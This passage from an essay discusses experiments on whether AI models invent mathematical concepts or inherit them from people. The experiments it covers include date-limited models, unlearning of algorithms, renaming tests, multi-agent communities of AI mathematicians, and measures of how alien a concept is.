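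Researchers have begun to train date-limited models, though on general texts and at a modest size. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion words and word fragments of English from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later ideas, such as the machine Turing described in 1936. Talkie is still far from doing so. When they showed it some programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, it managed only single lines or small changes to the examples. In its best result, given a function that shifts each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

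Talkie also reproduces facts from after its training cutoff, including the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later material can enter the training data through misdated documents or a modern editor's introductions and footnotes. In a mathematical test, one footnote in an edition of Gauss might be enough to reveal the concept of an ideal.

Leaks of later data into training texts are hard to detect. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for them with 2,344 historical events, measuring how improbable a model rates a description of each event and whether it can answer a question about it. A model without leaks should rate later events as less probable. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese, reports that this also happened in models whose training texts continued past 1840, including one trained on a collection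 that contained the test text. According to the description of another model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version was trained on some later data, so its developer trained a separate one.

Researchers face a choice between a weak model that hasn't seen the modern answer and a stronger one that probably has. The LessWrong post *can a language model discover heliocentrism* tried both. It first trained a small model, with 110 million weights, on astronomy from before Copernicus, after removing references to the Earth going round the Sun. The model occasionally produced a phrase about the Earth moving, but the text around it was incoherent. The post then gave the same texts to a larger model that had already been trained on modern material. This model's share of Earth-centred answers rose only from 8% to 15%, mostly because it wrote like a medieval astronomer more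 often. A Sun-centred answer from it would not have shown that it could discover heliocentrism, since it had almost certainly learned modern astronomy already.

More old text would help a little. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion words and word fragments, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the models behind the proofs of 2026, so if it failed to invent ideals, we would learn little about whether a stronger model could.

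### Removing one concept

A cheaper test is to suppress a single concept in a modern model. This is done by unlearning, which means training the model further until it stops revealing what it knows about the concept. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They then gave the models programming tasks that required a method about as fast as the suppressed one.

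Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms at least once without hints, and most of these were simple. One model recovered Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes through a network, in 88% of its attempts. None recovered Strassen's method of multiplying matrices, even with a general hint. With step-by-step instructions, one model succeeded 88% of the time, so unlearning had not destroyed its ability to write the program.

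This result fits Minsky's view that simple ideas are easy to find, and suggests that these models depend on inheritance for harder ones. But the models were small, and a larger one might have recovered more. Some of the successes may also reflect incomplete unlearning, since the models still revealed knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm in 18% to 28% of test questions afterward. Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum, is a more convincing case. One model revealed no knowledge of it in any test question, yet recovered it in 96% of attempts. But the tasks checked only answers and speed, so passing them doesn't by itself show that the model had the same idea.

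Zhao and colleagues also found that models rely heavily on names. Preventing models from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, reduced their success rate by an average of 23 percentage points. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a similar effect in physics. A model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87% of the time with the usual names and 48% with invented ones, no better than guessing. But it still recognised relativity every time, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory whatever its symbols are called.

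Mathematical concepts are likely to have the same problem, since their structure is visible. Lixing Li of the University of Oxford renamed everything in the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises that build up arithmetic from a few axioms. All the models tested took longer after the renaming, which suggests that familiar names had been helping them. But renaming addition doesn't remove a model's knowledge of how addition behaves.

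*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a more thorough test. Researchers would make a model unlearn a theorem, along with its paraphrases and the lemmas that lead to it, and then ask the model to prove it again in Lean. This might work for a theorem of moderate importance, but the more widely a concept is used, the more researchers would have to remove. Ideals appear throughout number theory and algebraic geometry, so erasing every trace of them would remove much of modern algebra too. If the model then failed the test, we wouldn't know which missing piece was responsible.

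### Communities of artificial mathematicians

*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) proposes a much larger experiment, in which perhaps a thousand isolated communities of AI systems each develop their own mathematics. The communities would differ in their training data, design, memory, goals, rules of reasoning and standards of good work. One might only do experiments, while another might use a logic that tolerates contradictions. A shared goal could be as open as explaining why something happens and developing whatever concepts that takes. Researchers would then compare the communities' results, concepts and failed attempts, and the order in which these appeared.

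Hadari and Koberda call a concept that keeps reappearing from very different starting points a conceptual attractor. Groups might be one. Researchers would learn most from the conditions under which a concept stops reappearing. If groups disappeared when communities no longer learned from human texts, that would be evidence that the communities had inherited them from humans. If they disappeared when communities had much larger memories, that would suggest that groups suit minds with small memories, like ours. If they survived every change, the case for forced concepts would be much stronger. Communities like these would also let researchers rerun the history of mathematics, which Barkeshli and colleagues think may resemble evolution, where natural laws limit what can happen but chance decides much of what does.

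For a small first experiment, Hadari and Koberda suggest a few communities that study finite networks of points and links. One would have to keep a record of its examples and conjectures, another could keep one but wouldn't have to, and a third would mainly search for formal proofs. Comparing them would show whether keeping a record affects which concepts a community invents.

They describe the obstacles to the full programme as enormous:

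- People, or AI systems built by people, would design the communities, which therefore probably couldn't escape human concepts entirely.
- Researchers might be unable to translate between two communities, and could miss a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form.
- Isolated communities might not study the same subject, or anything we would call mathematics.
- Changing one condition would change others. For example, a community with different rules of reasoning would also accept different theorems.

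They add that the experiment would use a lot of energy and that companies own the best models. Results from a finite number of communities also couldn't prove that every solver needs a concept, no matter how often it recurred.

A small experiment by Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, shows how much a system's designers can contribute without naming the answer. In the eighteenth century, Euler noticed that for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces always seemed to be 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame, with 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, gives 0. Mathematicians eventually explained the difference with homology, a theory that uses algebra to count holes.

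Aggarwal and colleagues built a system in which one program makes conjectures and another chooses which surfaces the first is given. The largest reward is for a statement that a prover can prove. The system found a connection between Euler's count and the numbers that homology uses, though nobody had given it either formula. However, the researchers had described each surface by matrices and supplied the standard measurements of those matrices. Each number in homology is one such measurement minus another. The system found the right subtractions, but much of its success depended on people having chosen what to measure.

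### Measuring the concepts in existing proofs

Other tests need no new training, because they start from definitions that AI has already written. Researchers could measure how much such a definition shortens other proofs by giving it to some solvers and not others, then setting both groups theorems it wasn't designed for. If the original problem required the definition, it should help people and many kinds of machine. An alien definition should help machines much more than people. If AI mostly inherits its concepts from people, its new definitions should rarely help more than those already in textbooks.

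However, a measure that counts only the lines a concept saves in existing proofs would miss the new questions the concept lets mathematicians ask. Asvin G. points out that the zeta function summarised what Gauss had seen in his tables of primes, but also let mathematicians ask questions that nobody would have thought to ask about the tables, such as what value the function takes at a particular point.

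We can also record who goes on to use the definition. People took up the von Mangoldt chain within weeks, as we would expect of a concept that is new but not alien. A definition that several unrelated models adopted but no person could use would suggest an alien concept. Models might, however, adopt a definition only because they learned it in training. To rule this out, researchers could take a model that finished training before the definition appeared, offer it the definition along with several alternatives, and see which it chooses.

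The length of a framework's shortest translation into human concepts is the most direct measure of how alien it is. In an invented example, a machine's proofs keep mentioning "tame" numbers. To test a number, the machine lists its divisors in order, crosses out the smallest and largest as a pair, and repeats until at most one is left. The number is tame if one is left. The divisors of 36 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 36, so 6 is left and 36 is tame. The divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, so none is left and 12 isn't tame.

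A reader could translate the procedure in about 30 words, but a better reader would notice that each pair of crossed-out divisors multiplies to the original number. A divisor is left over only if its square is the original number, so "tame" means "square". This shortens the translation to one word, plus a two-sentence proof.

Suppose the machine uses another property whose shortest known translation is 400 lines, and that this property appears in 1,000 proofs. The translation adds an average of less than half a line per proof, but a reader still has to understand all 400 lines before reading the first one. A test therefore needs to measure the effort of learning a definition separately from the total length of the translated proofs.

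As the "tame" example shows, the amount of explanation we measure for a concept is only an upper limit on what it needs. We also have to decide which definitions to assume the reader knows. Perfectoid spaces would look alien if we explained them in basic terms, because they depend on so many other definitions. A specialist who already knows most of those definitions would need far less explanation.

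### What each position predicts

The table assumes that the models are strong enough to solve the problems and that nothing has leaked into their training.

| Test | Problems force concepts | Machines build other concepts | AI inherits human concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model without the concept | It reinvents the concept or an equivalent | It solves the problem with something hard to translate | It gets stuck or works case by case |
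| Compare communities with different texts and designs | The same concepts recur | Concepts vary with memory and design | Human concepts recur only where communities learned from human texts |
| Give a new definition to other solvers | It shortens proofs for people and machines | It shortens proofs mainly for machines | It rarely beats a textbook definition |
| See who reuses the definition | People and unrelated models | Models, but few people | Few people or models, since older definitions do as well |
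| Look for the shortest translation | Short | Long, even after much effort | Short, once someone explains the proof properly |
| Stop rewarding readable proofs | The writing changes but the concepts stay | The concepts drift away from ours | The writing gets worse and the concepts change slowly |

Only the first two tests clearly separate forced concepts from inherited ones. Measurements on existing proofs are better at detecting alien concepts. The results could also be mixed, since a concept can be both forced and alien, and each position may be right about different concepts.

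### Problems, axioms and rewards

All of these tests depend on human choices. A question about whole numbers already contains the concept of a whole number, and a model that works in Lean starts from Lean's axioms and usually from Mathlib's definitions. Researchers could repeat a test with several sets of axioms, or let a system choose its own questions. Barkeshli and colleagues would expect such a system to propose new definitions, select a few as discoveries, add them to what it knows, and keep making new ones. They also want an independent check on whether it chose well. Human judgement is one of the possible checks they list, and using it would reintroduce human taste.

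Rewards during training can also introduce human concepts. Levine and colleagues trained talkie further to hold a conversation, using a modern Claude model to judge its answers. After this training, a smaller version wrote in lists, like a modern web page. Similarly, if a company rewards proofs that readers like, its models will probably favour concepts that readers know. Human concepts would then appear in the proofs whether or not the problems required them.

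Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model and rewarding only one for readable proofs, but the other copy's proofs would be harder to interpret. A model might also find a proof in some other way and then write it in human terms. Hadari and Koberda similarly warn that when a community of AI systems keeps no visible record of examples and conjectures, the systems may still represent them internally.

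### When two concepts are the same

Before we can say that a model has reinvented a concept, we have to decide what counts as the same concept. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), which introduced FERMAT, lists 180 functions, theorems and conjectures from number theory for a program to rediscover. The program could define an even number as one that 2 divides or as double another whole number. The researchers accepted different definitions of the same concept, but the number of possible definitions grows exponentially as concepts become more complicated, so nobody could list every acceptable definition of an ideal.

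Hadari and Koberda suggest, as a general rule, that a translation between two communities' languages should preserve which statements follow from which, and that translating there and back should give something provably equivalent to the original. Both definitions of evenness pass this test, as cryptomorphic definitions do in general. But someone has to find the translation first, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. They therefore allow a community's possession of a concept to be judged present, absent or unresolved.

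The unresolved cases could change the answer. Suppose 100 communities solve a problem, and we find the concept of a group in 60, show that it is absent from 20, and can't tell for the other 20. Hadari and Koberda would report 75%, which is 60 of the 80 settled cases, and give the number of unresolved cases separately. The true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Excluding the unresolved cases would probably make human concepts look more universal than they are, because a community with a truly alien framework would be among the hardest to translate. A better translator, whether a person or an AI system, could settle some of these cases, but would probably recognise its own concepts most easily.
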